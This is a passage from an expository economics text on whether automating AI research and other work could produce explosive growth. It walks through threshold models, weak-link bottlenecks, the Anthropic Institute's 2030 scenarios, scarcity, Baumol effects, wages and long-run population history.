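That work became part of the most complete model of these loops so far, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) Working Paper 35155. Tom Davidson of Forethought wrote the paper with the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. Korinek now works at Anthropic's research institute but did this research at the University of Virginia.

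The model has three kinds of research and one sector that produces final output:

- Software research makes AI more efficient.
- Hardware research improves the quality of chips.
- General research raises TFP in the rest of the economy.
- Final production makes the goods and services that people consume or invest, including the chips themselves.

AI can do some share of the tasks in each sector, and people do the rest. The supply of AI labor is software efficiency times chip quality times the number of chips. More AI labor raises output in every sector, which increases the supply of AI labor in three ways: software improves, chips improve, and higher output pays for more chips. The first two are technological feedback and the third is economic feedback.

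To see whether growth explodes, suppose the supply of AI labor rises by 1%, and trace how much further AI labor this eventually creates. If AI does a share *f* of the tasks in a research sector, 1% more AI labor raises research effort there by *f*%. That eventually raises the level of technology by *f*/β%, because diminishing returns absorb the rest. For general research, the investment multiplier, 1 divided by the labor share, applies as well. In final production, 1% more AI labor eventually raises output by *f*%. Adding up the four effects gives the condition for an explosion:

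*f*<sub>software</sub>/β<sub>software</sub> + *f*<sub>hardware</sub>/β<sub>hardware</sub> + *f*<sub>general</sub>/(β<sub>general</sub> × labor share) + *f*<sub>production</sub> > 1

Growth accelerates if the total is above one, because each round of feedback is larger than the last. If the total is below one, each round is smaller and growth settles at a constant, though higher, rate. The general-research term is the same expression Aghion, Jones and Jones derived for research as a whole. If AI does all of final production and no research, the total is exactly one. This is the case of the fully automated economy without technical progress, in which growth is constant.

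Davidson and colleagues use a β of about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the whole economy. With a labor share of two thirds, the condition becomes:

1 × *f*<sub>software</sub> + 5 × *f*<sub>hardware</sub> + 0.48 × *f*<sub>general</sub> + 1 × *f*<sub>production</sub> > 1

Suppose AI does 10% of the tasks in every sector. The total is then 0.75, so 1% more AI labor creates another 0.75%, which creates another 0.56%, and so on. These additions shrink, so the initial 1% grows to 4%. If AI does 20% of the tasks, the total is 1.5, and 1% more AI labor creates another 1.5%, then 2.2%, then 3.4%, and the increases keep growing without limit.

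Hardware research has such a large effect because its β is low. Automating 1% of it moves the economy as far toward explosive growth as automating 5% of final production or about 10% of general research.

### How much automation would it take?

If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the threshold is 1 divided by 7.48, or 13%. It is 17% if AI works only on software and hardware research, and 20% if it works only on hardware research. If it works only on software research, AI would have to do 100% of the tasks just to reach the threshold.

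The table compares these figures with what the same condition gives if one of the estimates of β is wrong.

| Where AI does part of the work | With the estimates above | If β for hardware is 0.4 | If β for software is 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research and production | 13% | 20% | 14% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% | 29% | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Software research only | 100% | 100% | no explosion |

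*Share of tasks that AI has to do for growth to explode.*

The result for software alone depends most on β, whose value is uncertain. Software research could explode without help from the rest of the economy if β were slightly below 1, but not if it were slightly above 1, however much of the research AI did. Data on software research are too poor to settle which side of 1 it is on. Cunningham and colleagues also get a value of 1 by assuming that software efficiency and research effort have each been tripling every year, but they have no data on how AI companies divide their research spending.

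The other thresholds depend mainly on the β for hardware. This number is better measured, because there are more than four decades of data on chip density, but it may not hold in future. If chips approach physical limits, β could rise well above 0.2. Doubling it to 0.4 would double the threshold for hardware research alone, although growth could still explode with AI doing well under half the tasks.

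Passing a threshold would not make growth jump suddenly. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article for general readers, that automating 8% of tasks in every sector would already double steady growth. They add that growth just above the threshold could take many decades to become infinite. An economy at 12% automation and one at 14% might therefore look much alike for a long time, though only the second would be on an explosive path.

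### The singularity within six years

The model's most striking result is a singularity within six years. It comes from a simulation, calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. The simulation shows how fast growth could accelerate after that much automation, but it doesn't estimate when AI will be able to do all software research.

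Such modest automation elsewhere is enough because software research alone contributes 1 to the condition's total, exactly the threshold. The 5% automation in other sectors adds 0.25 through hardware, 0.02 through general research and 0.05 through final production, which raises the total to 1.32.

The speed comes from the interaction between software and computing power. When β and λ are both 1 and AI does all software research, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to computing power. Suppose efficiency triples every year at first. Once computing power has grown tenfold, efficiency grows ten times as fast, multiplying by 3<sup>10</sup>, or about 59,000, in a year. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has been doubling every seven months. At that pace, a tenfold increase would take about two years.

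This is also where the result is hardest to believe. If it takes months to train each new AI system, a 59,000-fold improvement in a year would require enormous gains from a handful of training runs. Ord's argument about research cycles applies here, as do his doubts about how far efficiency can rise before it reaches a limit. The simulation gives a better idea of how soon growth might become very fast than of when, or whether, anything would become infinite.

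The six-year figure also depends on the estimate for software. If β for software were about 1.5 instead of 1, the software term would fall to 0.67, the total would be just below one, and the model would no longer produce a singularity. Doubling the β for hardware would weaken the feedback but leave the total at 1.2, still above the threshold of one.

Both the simulation and the thresholds make the generous assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. If AI does 13% of the tasks in a research field, a millionfold increase in AI labor then raises research effort sixfold, even if people do no more of the other 87%. But the work left to people might hold research back much sooner. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

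## How far do the tasks left to people hold growth back?

In the four-sector model of Davidson and colleagues, growth can explode once AI does 13% of tasks, but only if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. If the elasticity is lower, production needs every task, and the tasks left to people limit growth much more. Economists call a task a weak link if it limits total output because production needs it and it improves slowly. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

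### Why unlimited software would add so little

Suppose production consists of ten equally important tasks with an elasticity of 0.5 between them. Total output *Y* then depends on the amount of each task, *y*, as follows:

1/*Y* = 0.1/*y*₁ + 0.1/*y*₂ + … + 0.1/*y*₁₀

If the amount of each of the ten tasks is 1, output is 1, and doubling all ten amounts doubles output. If a machine performs the first task in unlimited quantity, the first term disappears and output rises to 1/0.9, a gain of 11%. Even with unlimited amounts of nine tasks, output is only 10. The same arithmetic applies to a job with ten one-hour steps, where making one step instantaneous cuts the total time from ten hours to nine.

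Losing a task lowers output much more than improving it raises output. If the first task stopped, output would fall to zero. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, illustrates weak links with software, which accounts for about 2% of US GDP. If software became free and unlimited, the economy would be only about 2% richer. But an AI that was superhuman at programming could do great damage if someone used it to hack the financial system. Jones therefore argues that weak links may delay AI's benefits while bringing its risks forward.

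The 2% figure comes from a general formula in Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* When some tasks become unlimited and nothing else changes, total output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − share))<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>

where "share" is the part of GDP that those tasks account for and σ is the elasticity between tasks. The exponent is 1 when σ is 0.5, and it grows without limit as σ approaches one. The table applies the formula to software, to all cognitive work (which Jones and Tonetti put at half of labor income, or a third of GDP) and to 95% of the economy.

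| What becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Tasks worth 95% of GDP | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

*Total output as a multiple of its current level.*

The result for software is small at any of these elasticities, but the result for 95% of the economy ranges from less than a fourfold gain to an 8,000-fold one. The exact elasticity therefore matters most when automation is nearly complete. (Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives the 19% gain for AI that replaces half of all economic inputs. The formula gives 19% for a third, so this looks like a slip.)

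The calculation rests on the strong assumption that nothing else changes, so when AI takes over all cognitive work, the people who used to do it stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs, twice as many people would be doing those jobs, and the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be 48% instead of 19%. Firms would also build more machines and find new uses for free software. The small numbers therefore best describe the immediate effect of a breakthrough, before the economy adjusts.

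### Is the elasticity really below one?

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labor. Most of these studies find values below one. One survey reports an average of 0.3, while individual recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Strictly, these numbers are upper limits for the elasticity between tasks. When machines get cheaper, firms also give them tasks that people used to do, which makes capital and labor look easier to substitute than the tasks themselves are.

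Computers provide a more direct check. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing were a good substitute for everything else, firms would have devoted a growing share of their spending to it. Computing's share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom but has since fallen to 3.0%. Prices fell faster than use increased, as one would expect with an elasticity of substitution below one.

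Weak links also exist within a single job. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and that they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and faster scan-reading makes the rest of their work more valuable. Drivers for ride-hailing apps are more exposed, because a self-driving car takes over nearly the whole job.

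### How much of past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti also try to measure what automation has contributed since 1950. Their results have changed between drafts. The figures here are from Version 0.4, dated March 29, 2026, the latest full version, which is still labeled "preliminary".

TFP in US private business grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti split that growth into two parts:

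TFP growth = general improvement + capital share × machines' lead

General improvement includes people getting better at their tasks and anything else that raises productivity everywhere. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people do, in percentage points a year. It adds to growth only in proportion to the capital share, because machines do only some of the work.

To separate the two parts, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks. Official statistics don't record this, so they used Deep Research, an AI research tool from OpenAI. For each industry, the tool listed essential tasks that people could in principle do, such as attaching tires in a car factory. It then estimated how much of each task machines did in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They took over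 about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

As machines take over tasks, the same workforce can concentrate on fewer of them. With an elasticity of 0.3, automation at 1.7% a year should raise the measured productivity of labor by about 2.4% a year. The actual increase was 2.3%, so automation accounts for all of it, and general improvement is zero or slightly negative. The machines' lead must then explain all TFP growth, so it must be at least 3.6 percentage points a year.

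Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that almost all spending went to the work people did. By 2023 the capital share would have been close to zero instead of 42%, and further improvements in machines would have made almost no difference to output. TFP growth would have been 87% lower. Under the same assumption, growth in farming since 1950 would have been 28% lower. Among industries with data from 1987, growth would have been 57% lower in car making, 50% lower in retail and in software, and 20% lower in computers.

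In this model, automating a task brings no gain at first, because a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same. The gain comes in later years, as the machine improves much faster than the worker would have. Making machines better at what they already do is therefore worth little in the long run unless they also take on new tasks.

The 87% depends heavily on uncertain assumptions. It falls to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1 and rises to 134% if it is 0.5. The higher figure would mean that productivity had shrunk for seven decades. The automation rate matters even more. If machines took over tasks at half the pace obtained from the AI tool, their lead over people would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the growth would have to have come from somewhere else. In Version 0.3 (January 2026), Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their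 results. They plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary, but consistent answers could still be wrong. The calculation also assumes that inventors would have improved machines just as quickly with no new tasks to use them for.

### Two simulations of the next decades

To model future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model and run it with two settings. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and this automation makes production and research cheaper, which leads to more ideas.

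In the first scenario, AI continues the pattern of the past, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

In the second scenario, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. The simulation begins in about 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, twice the historical trend. The US economy has not followed that path, so even if AI began improving everything at the pace of computers, income would become infinite later than the simulation shows. The numbers are still changing, and slides that Jones presented in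 May 2026 show growth of 13% in 2040 for this scenario.

Long-run growth depends on whether machines eventually do every task. If they do, growth explodes in both simulations. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth accelerates for a while and then falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year, about a quarter of today's growth rate. In the first simulation, these two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so economists could not tell from growth figures in the coming decades which one the economy was on.

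The slow simulation is also less reassuring beyond its first 50 years. Jones and Tonetti calculate the strength of the feedback between ideas and automation, and growth explodes if this number is above 1. It is about 2 in the computer scenario and 0.95 in the scenario that continues the past. With population growing by 1% a year, a value of 0.95 means that growth eventually climbs to 19% a year, while 0.9 would give 9% and 1 would give an explosion. Nobody can measure the feedback precisely enough to tell these values apart. The model therefore supports the claim that acceleration would be slow much better than any claim about where it would stop.

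### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logic to a much shorter period. The Anthropic Institute, the AI company Anthropic's research institute, published the paper in September 2026. Korinek also worked on the four-sector explosion model and Jones on the weak-links paper, so it is not independent of the work described so far.

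Korinek and colleagues' model separates workers whose cognitive work AI can affect (managers, professionals, and sales and office staff) from everyone else, including electricians and care workers, whose work it can't affect. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. They describe three scenarios, which differ in how much work AI can do by the start of 2030, how widely people use it and how much it helps, but they don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

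| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with or by AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with a path without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

*Without AI, GDP would grow by 2% a year, the labor share would be 60% and unemployment 3.8%.*

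In the extreme scenario, the 30% of all work amounts to almost half of cognitive work. Growth of 15% is below the usual threshold for explosive growth, but it would still double income per person about every five years. Cognitive workers earn 11.5% less than they would without AI, while everyone else earns 34% more because their work, the weak link, has become the scarce input.

An elasticity of 0.5 is thus compatible with very fast growth if AI spreads quickly enough. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of the economy's tasks and that people used it for a tenth of the work within them, or 1.4% of all work. The extreme scenario assumes that this share will rise about twentyfold in three and a half years. It shows what such a rise would do to the economy but provides no evidence that one is coming. They also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026, and the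 median answers produce something close to the substantial scenario. This result reflects public expectations and is not an expert forecast.

The 15% also depends on a huge amount of investment. By 2030 the capital stock in the extreme scenario is 56% larger than it would be without AI, and this contributes more to the gain in GDP than higher productivity does. In the model, capital without AI is worth about 3.5 years of output, so a 56% increase is worth almost two years. To add that much in three and a half years, the economy would have to invest roughly half of GDP every year on top of its normal investment. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption allows more new capital than historical saving rates would, but argue that most of it would be computing equipment, which companies can build in a year or two and finance from around the world. If construction took longer, growth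 in 2030 would be lower.

The model assumes that robots make no rapid progress, which is the main reason its scenarios stop in 2030, and that machines don't get better at the tasks they already did before 2024. Growth could be faster if either assumption is wrong. The model also leaves out recessions, financial crises and falling demand from people who lose their jobs, all of which would slow growth.

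The model cannot produce a singularity, for two reasons. First, its research makes people more productive but never improves AI or automates anything, so it lacks the feedback loop that drives the explosion models. AI does enlarge the research budget by raising GDP, since research gets the same share of GDP each year as it would without AI, but this adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. The model can include gains from AI improving itself only through the path it assumes for AI's abilities. Second, AI can never affect more than the 62% of work that is cognitive. People do the rest indefinitely, and because the elasticity of substitution is below one, the total gain stays finite however good AI becomes.

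### Can automation outrun the weak links?

Davidson and colleagues found that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. A bottleneck task limits growth only while people have to do it. Once a machine takes over, the task can improve as fast as the other automated tasks, and the people who used to do it can work on those that remain.

In the weak-links model, when machines are plentiful, automation makes output grow at 1/(1 − σ) times the rate at which machines take over the remaining tasks. For automation alone to produce growth of 20% a year, machines would have to take over about 14% of the remaining tasks every year if the elasticity σ is 0.3, or 10% if it is 0.5. The number of tasks left to people would then halve every five to seven years. At the 1.7% a year that Jones and Tonetti estimate for the period since 1950, halving takes about 41 years. In the Anthropic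 Institute's extreme scenario, the rate averages roughly 9% a year.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about the pace of automation, and the two sides agree on more than one would expect from their headline numbers. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between them largely to the weight that economists give to weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, calls much of the talk sensible but predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Jones himself expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

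Low elasticities might even help automation. When production needs every task, the tasks machines do badly become expensive, which gives firms a reason to work on automating them. Farboodi and colleagues prove a version of this for machines that learn from data. If the elasticity between tasks is low enough relative to how quickly additional data lose their value, machines keep improving about as fast at tasks they can barely do as at tasks they have mastered, and the share of tasks that are automated approaches 100%. The proof assumes that every task generates data machines can learn from, which is less obvious for comforting a frightened patient than for writing software.

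Another objection is that past elasticities may be a poor guide to general-purpose AI, because researchers estimated them from machines that each did a narrow range of things. A combine harvester cannot do the farm's accounts, so a farm with more harvesters still needs an accountant. An AI that can learn most jobs could move to wherever workers are scarce, as people do now. In the weak-links model this would appear as faster automation rather than a higher elasticity between tasks, but a study that compared only capital and labor would find that the two had become much better substitutes. Even for today's economy, estimates differ, and Korinek and colleagues note that some studies of how easily one occupation's work replaces another's find elasticities above one.

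The objection is strongest for cognitive work, where one system already handles many different tasks. It is weaker for physical work and for services in which customers want a person. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people will probably still be doing for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sports. A sufficiently capable robot could do the wiring, but no improvement in machines would automate professional sports, because spectators pay to watch people. Such activities would stop growth only if people could not do without them. If people were happy with a fixed amount of sport and ever more of everything else, sport would not limit the rest.

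### Energy, materials, permits and building time

Some limits on growth would remain even if machines could do everything people do. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, to the idea that AI could make growth about ten times faster. They judged that most of the objections were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that such explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace most human labor, but that high confidence in it was unwarranted. They left open how strong regulation would be and how severe physical bottlenecks would be, among other questions.

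AI cannot create more land or natural resources, as Conversable Economist points out. But in Trammell and Korinek's analysis, such fixed inputs stop growth only if they are so hard to replace that their share of income keeps rising.

The supply of energy rules out infinite output, but it doesn't rule out a few decades of explosive growth. People use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth receives roughly 170,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew in step with output, the economy could double about 13 times before it needed all of that sunlight. That would take more than 450 years at 2% growth and about 35 years at 30%. Greater efficiency would delay that point, while waste heat or competing uses of land would bring it closer.

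The more immediate difficulty is building power plants, mines and factories quickly enough. Binder calculated that delivery and construction delays would lengthen the doubling time of a fully automated economy only from 16 months to 18, but in that economy robots do the building. Until robots are good enough, electricians and construction workers have to build the data centers and the power lines that supply them. AI does not replace these workers in the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, but the model does not track who builds its new capital, so it may understate how much a shortage of them would slow growth.

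Permits and safety tests are a different kind of weak link, because more output elsewhere doesn't shorten them. Suppose a power plant takes one year to design, three years to get approved and three years to build. If AI makes the design instantaneous, the project takes six years instead of seven. If robots then halve the construction time, it takes four and a half years, and approval accounts for two thirds of that. Similarly, designing a drug faster doesn't shorten a medical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

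Governments can shorten such procedures, and they would have more reason to do so if each year of delay meant losing much more output. They could also add new ones if voters wanted to protect jobs or feared the technology. Jones uses self-driving cars to show how long the last steps can take. In 2005, several completed a desert race organized by the US military's research agency, but more than 20 years later most cars still have human drivers.

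## Would explosive growth end scarcity?

Wynne and Derr say that scarcity "is solved" in the world of the red line. People who call such a world post-scarcity may mean that output per person is very high, that many goods cost almost nothing, or that nobody has to ration anything. Rationing means deciding who gets something when there isn't enough for everyone who wants it. Today we ration mostly by price, and sometimes by queue or lottery.

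None of the models described so far predicts an end to rationing. The explosive models predict very high output, and models with several goods also predict that whatever machines make best becomes very cheap relative to everything else. But output is still scarce even in a fully automated economy. People have to choose between consuming it and saving it to build new machines, because a factory that is building robots can't build cars at the same time.

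### Keynes's forecast for 2030

The hope of ending scarcity is older than computers. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He thought humanity would by then have solved its "economic problem", or come close, if there were no major wars or much population growth. People might then work fifteen hours a week, mainly because they would be unhappy without work.

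Keynes distinguished absolute needs, such as food, which people have regardless of what their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they satisfy only by rising above others. He thought that growth could soon satisfy absolute needs but accepted that relative needs might be insatiable. He therefore predicted that people would come to prefer free time to more goods, not that they would have everything they wanted.

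Keynes was right about output. *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021) finds that British GDP per person was a little over five times as high in 2011 as in 1931. *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (Friedman, 2015) puts the United States on course for an eightfold increase by 2029. According to Avenir Suisse, a Swiss think tank, real income per person in Switzerland is about six times its 1930 level.

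The fifteen-hour week that Keynes predicted is still far off. The average American workweek fell from 47 hours in 1930 to about 39 in 1970 and has hardly changed since. His prediction looks better over a whole lifetime. Crafts calculates that a 20-year-old British man in 2011 could expect 58% more hours of leisure and unpaid work at home than one in 1931, mostly because of longer life and retirement. That is probably more than Keynes would have expected, although some of the extra time goes to housework.

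Friedman thinks people kept working mainly because the typical family received much less than the average suggests. Median family income in the United States grew by 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, but by only 0.3% a year from 1973 to 2012. At its average pace over the whole period, median income would grow to about 3.5 times its starting level in a century, which is below Keynes's range. The slowdown also began at about the time the workweek stopped shrinking.

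This can't be the whole explanation, because people with good incomes work long hours too. By 2014, highly educated British men worked longer hours than men with little education, and longer than highly educated men had forty years earlier. So far, growth has not brought most people to the point where they want no more. Keynes's century is weak evidence of what they would want if they were a thousand times richer.

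### What would stay limited

*Economics in the Age of AI*, a column from RIETI, a Japanese government research institute, lists things that would remain limited in a fully automated society, including land, location, natural environments, energy, rare metals and social status.

People can ease some of these limits by learning to use less energy or metal for the same result. Nordhaus estimates that the energy needed for a calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Location is much harder to economize on. If everyone in a city becomes ten times richer, there is still a limited number of homes beside the park, and people bid more for them.

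Attention is also limited. If AI made a million good films a day, each viewer would still have time for only a few, and filmmakers would compete harder for an audience. Status is limited by definition, since only a tenth of the population can be in the top tenth.

### How GDP counts goods that are almost free

Real GDP growth is an average of the growth in the quantities of different goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. If a good accounts for 2% of spending and its quantity rises by 10%, it adds about 0.2 percentage points to growth. When its price falls faster than its quantity rises, its share of spending shrinks, and further increases in quantity add less to growth. A good that consumers get for free has no weight in their spending, however useful it is.

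Nordhaus gives the example of computers, which made up about 2% of US consumer spending in 2000 and were getting about 10% cheaper each year relative to other goods. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, their share should rise to 2.6% after ten years, which is close to what happened. Their contribution to consumption growth would then rise from 0.20 to 0.26 percentage points a year. So even a good with very rapid technical progress and fairly elastic demand can have a small effect on total consumption growth.

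The weights reflect what people would pay for a little more of a good, not what they would lose without it. Tap water is cheap because one more glass is worth little, although nobody could live without water. AI could therefore improve people's lives a great deal without adding much to GDP. For the same reason, an enormous increase in the quantity of some digital product could put GDP per capita on the red line only if people kept spending a large share of their money on that product.

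### The Baumol effect and its opposite

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol argued that spending tends to shift toward the things that improve most slowly, a pattern now called the Baumol effect. A barber today may cut hair no faster than a barber did a century ago, but earns far more. As Rinehart (2024) explains in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, employers in such jobs have to compete for workers with industries where productivity is rising. Haircuts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people keep buying them, a growing share of spending goes to services that hardly improve, and overall growth slows.

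Nordhaus calls the opposite case, in which spending shifts toward the fast-improving goods and overall growth speeds up, "growth euphoria".

Suppose an economy makes only gadgets and haircuts, and people initially spend half their money on each. Productivity rises by 20% a year for gadgets but never rises for haircuts. Gadgets become 100 times cheaper relative to haircuts in 23 years and 10,000 times cheaper in 46. The effect on growth depends on how readily consumers substitute gadgets for haircuts.

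| Year | Gadgets' share of spending, elasticity 0.5 | Growth, elasticity 0.5 | Gadgets' share of spending, elasticity 2 | Growth, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 23 | 9% | 1.8% | 99% | 19.8% |
| 46 | 1% | 0.2% | 99.99% | 20% |

*Invented example with a fixed workforce and continuous compounding. Growth is that of total real consumption.*

With an elasticity of 0.5, growth almost stops, although gadget-making improves as fast as ever. After 46 years, people have about 200 times as many gadgets and twice as many haircuts, but total real consumption is only 3.9 times as high. Measured at the original prices, when gadgets were still expensive, it would be 100 times as high, while at the final prices it would only have doubled. US statisticians update the price weights every year, which gives a figure close to 3.9.

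With an elasticity of 2, real consumption rises about 5,000-fold in the same 46 years, though growth never exceeds the 20% rate at which gadget-making improves.

To test which way spending has moved, Nordhaus compared changes in price with changes in spending across 89 categories of US consumption from 1929 to 2012. On average, the categories whose prices fell fastest lost a little of their share of spending. This is a weak Baumol effect, which lowered growth in total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

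Six categories related to information technology, including internet services and telecommunications, look more like growth euphoria because their combined share of spending rose in every period while their prices fell. But when Nordhaus analyzed the six separately, he found no consistent sign of elastic demand. The test also assumes that price changes come from technology and not from shifts in what people want. One product with rapidly falling prices could in principle take over most spending, so an average over 89 categories can't rule out that AI will make such a product.

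### Would people still pay for people?

Spending also shifts because people get richer. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes account for more than 75% of the historical shifts between farming, manufacturing and services, and changes in relative prices explain the rest. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, largely because people can eat only so much. Imas expects something similar to happen to everything machines can make, with people spending more of their growing incomes on teachers, therapists, hospitality and crafts, where they value human involvement.

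Experiments by Imas and colleagues suggest that exclusivity is part of the appeal. Participants would pay about twice as much for a product when they learned that some people, chosen at random, would not be able to get it. In another experiment, where people bid for art prints, being one of a kind added 44% to the value of prints by human artists but only 21% to the value of prints made with AI. These results show that the preference exists, but not how much of a vastly larger income people would spend to satisfy it.

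Philip Trammell makes the opposite prediction in a podcast interview, Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. He imagines a Mongolian thinking about automation centuries ago, who might have expected people to get their fill of horses, yogurt and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, new products kept appearing, and the share of spending on singers stayed tiny. Trammell expects machines to keep creating new things to buy, but accepts that either outcome is possible. Imas agrees that the data needed to settle the matter do not exist.

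If Imas is right, workers keep a substantial share of income, but measured growth slows as spending moves to services that machines can't improve. If Trammell is right, growth can stay high, but most income goes to the owners of machines.

### Who would receive the output?

GDP per capita is an average, so it can rise enormously while most people gain little. Nordhaus points out that even if owners of capital received nearly all income, the average person would still become rich, because people ultimately own the companies, either directly or through institutions such as governments. But whether a typical person became rich would depend on who owned how much and on taxes and benefits, which the growth models don't determine.

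People who live on their pay benefit from growth only if output rises faster than the labor share falls. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If the newcomers have the same skills as existing workers, wages return to their original level once the economy has built enough equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, the total pay of existing workers rises, because the two groups can specialize.

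This changes if production also needs something fixed, such as land. Suppose all technical progress goes into machines, and owners of natural resources always receive a share *n* of income. Wages are then proportional to

*Y*<sup>1 − ρ/(1 − *n*)</sup>

where *Y* is output and ρ is 1 − 1/ε, with ε the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers. The table shows what happens to wages when output grows 1,000-fold.

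| Elasticity between machines and workers | Without a fixed resource | With a fixed resource earning 5% of income |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 26 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Perfect substitutes | 1.0 | 0.7 |

*Wages as a multiple of their starting level, with a fixed number of workers whose own productivity doesn't change.*

The labor share falls towards zero in every row, but wages can rise 32-fold or fall by 30%. Without a fixed resource, wages rise whenever machines are imperfect substitutes for people, as in Nordhaus's simulation. With a fixed resource that earns a share *n* of income, wages fall once the elasticity of substitution between machines and people exceeds 1/*n*, which is 20 if the share is 5% and 5 if it is 20%. Machines then take up so much of the resource that an extra worker adds less to output than before.

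Even the workers in the top row could afford much less land. Because landowners always receive 5% of income, rents rise 1,000-fold along with output, while wages rise only 26-fold. An hour's pay would buy far more output than before but rent less than a thirtieth as much land.

Even without a shortage of land, wages can fall as capital moves from workers' equipment into robots. Trammell and Korinek show that pay then rises only if workers' productivity grows fast enough to make up for the lost equipment. If capital earns a third of income in the work people still do, workers' productivity has to grow more than half as fast as robots' productivity. If robots improve by 10% a year, workers have to improve by more than 5% a year, well above the historical rate of about 2%.

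Workers would not all do equally well. In the nineteenth century, employers paid a premium for "lightning calculators", people who could add up several columns of figures at once. Nordhaus recounts how calculating machines ended that premium, though wages in general kept rising. People in such jobs can share in the gains if they move to work that machines do less well. But some won't be able to learn the skills, and their pay can keep falling even as total wages rise.

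## Does the history of growth show that it can accelerate?

US GDP per capita has stayed close to a trend of about 1.9% growth a year since 1870. Engines, electricity and computers transformed whole industries during that time, but none of them permanently raised the growth rate. If AI is like them, it will help sustain growth, as on the chart's orange line.

The trend cannot be very old, however. If growth had always been 1.9%, output per person in about 1790 would have been roughly $1,000 in today's money, which is bare subsistence, and before that it would have been too low to live on. Americans at the time were better off than that, so growth must have been slower at first and sped up later.

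Growth in the world as a whole has sped up far more over thousands of years. The longest record is of population. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) compiled estimates going back a million years.

| Period | Population growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC | 0.0007% | 95,000 years |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.037% | 1,900 years |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 0.073% | 950 years |
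| 1800 to 1850 | 0.58% | 120 years |
| 1960 to 1970 | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980 to 1990 | 1.8% | 38 years |

*World population, from Kremer's estimates.*

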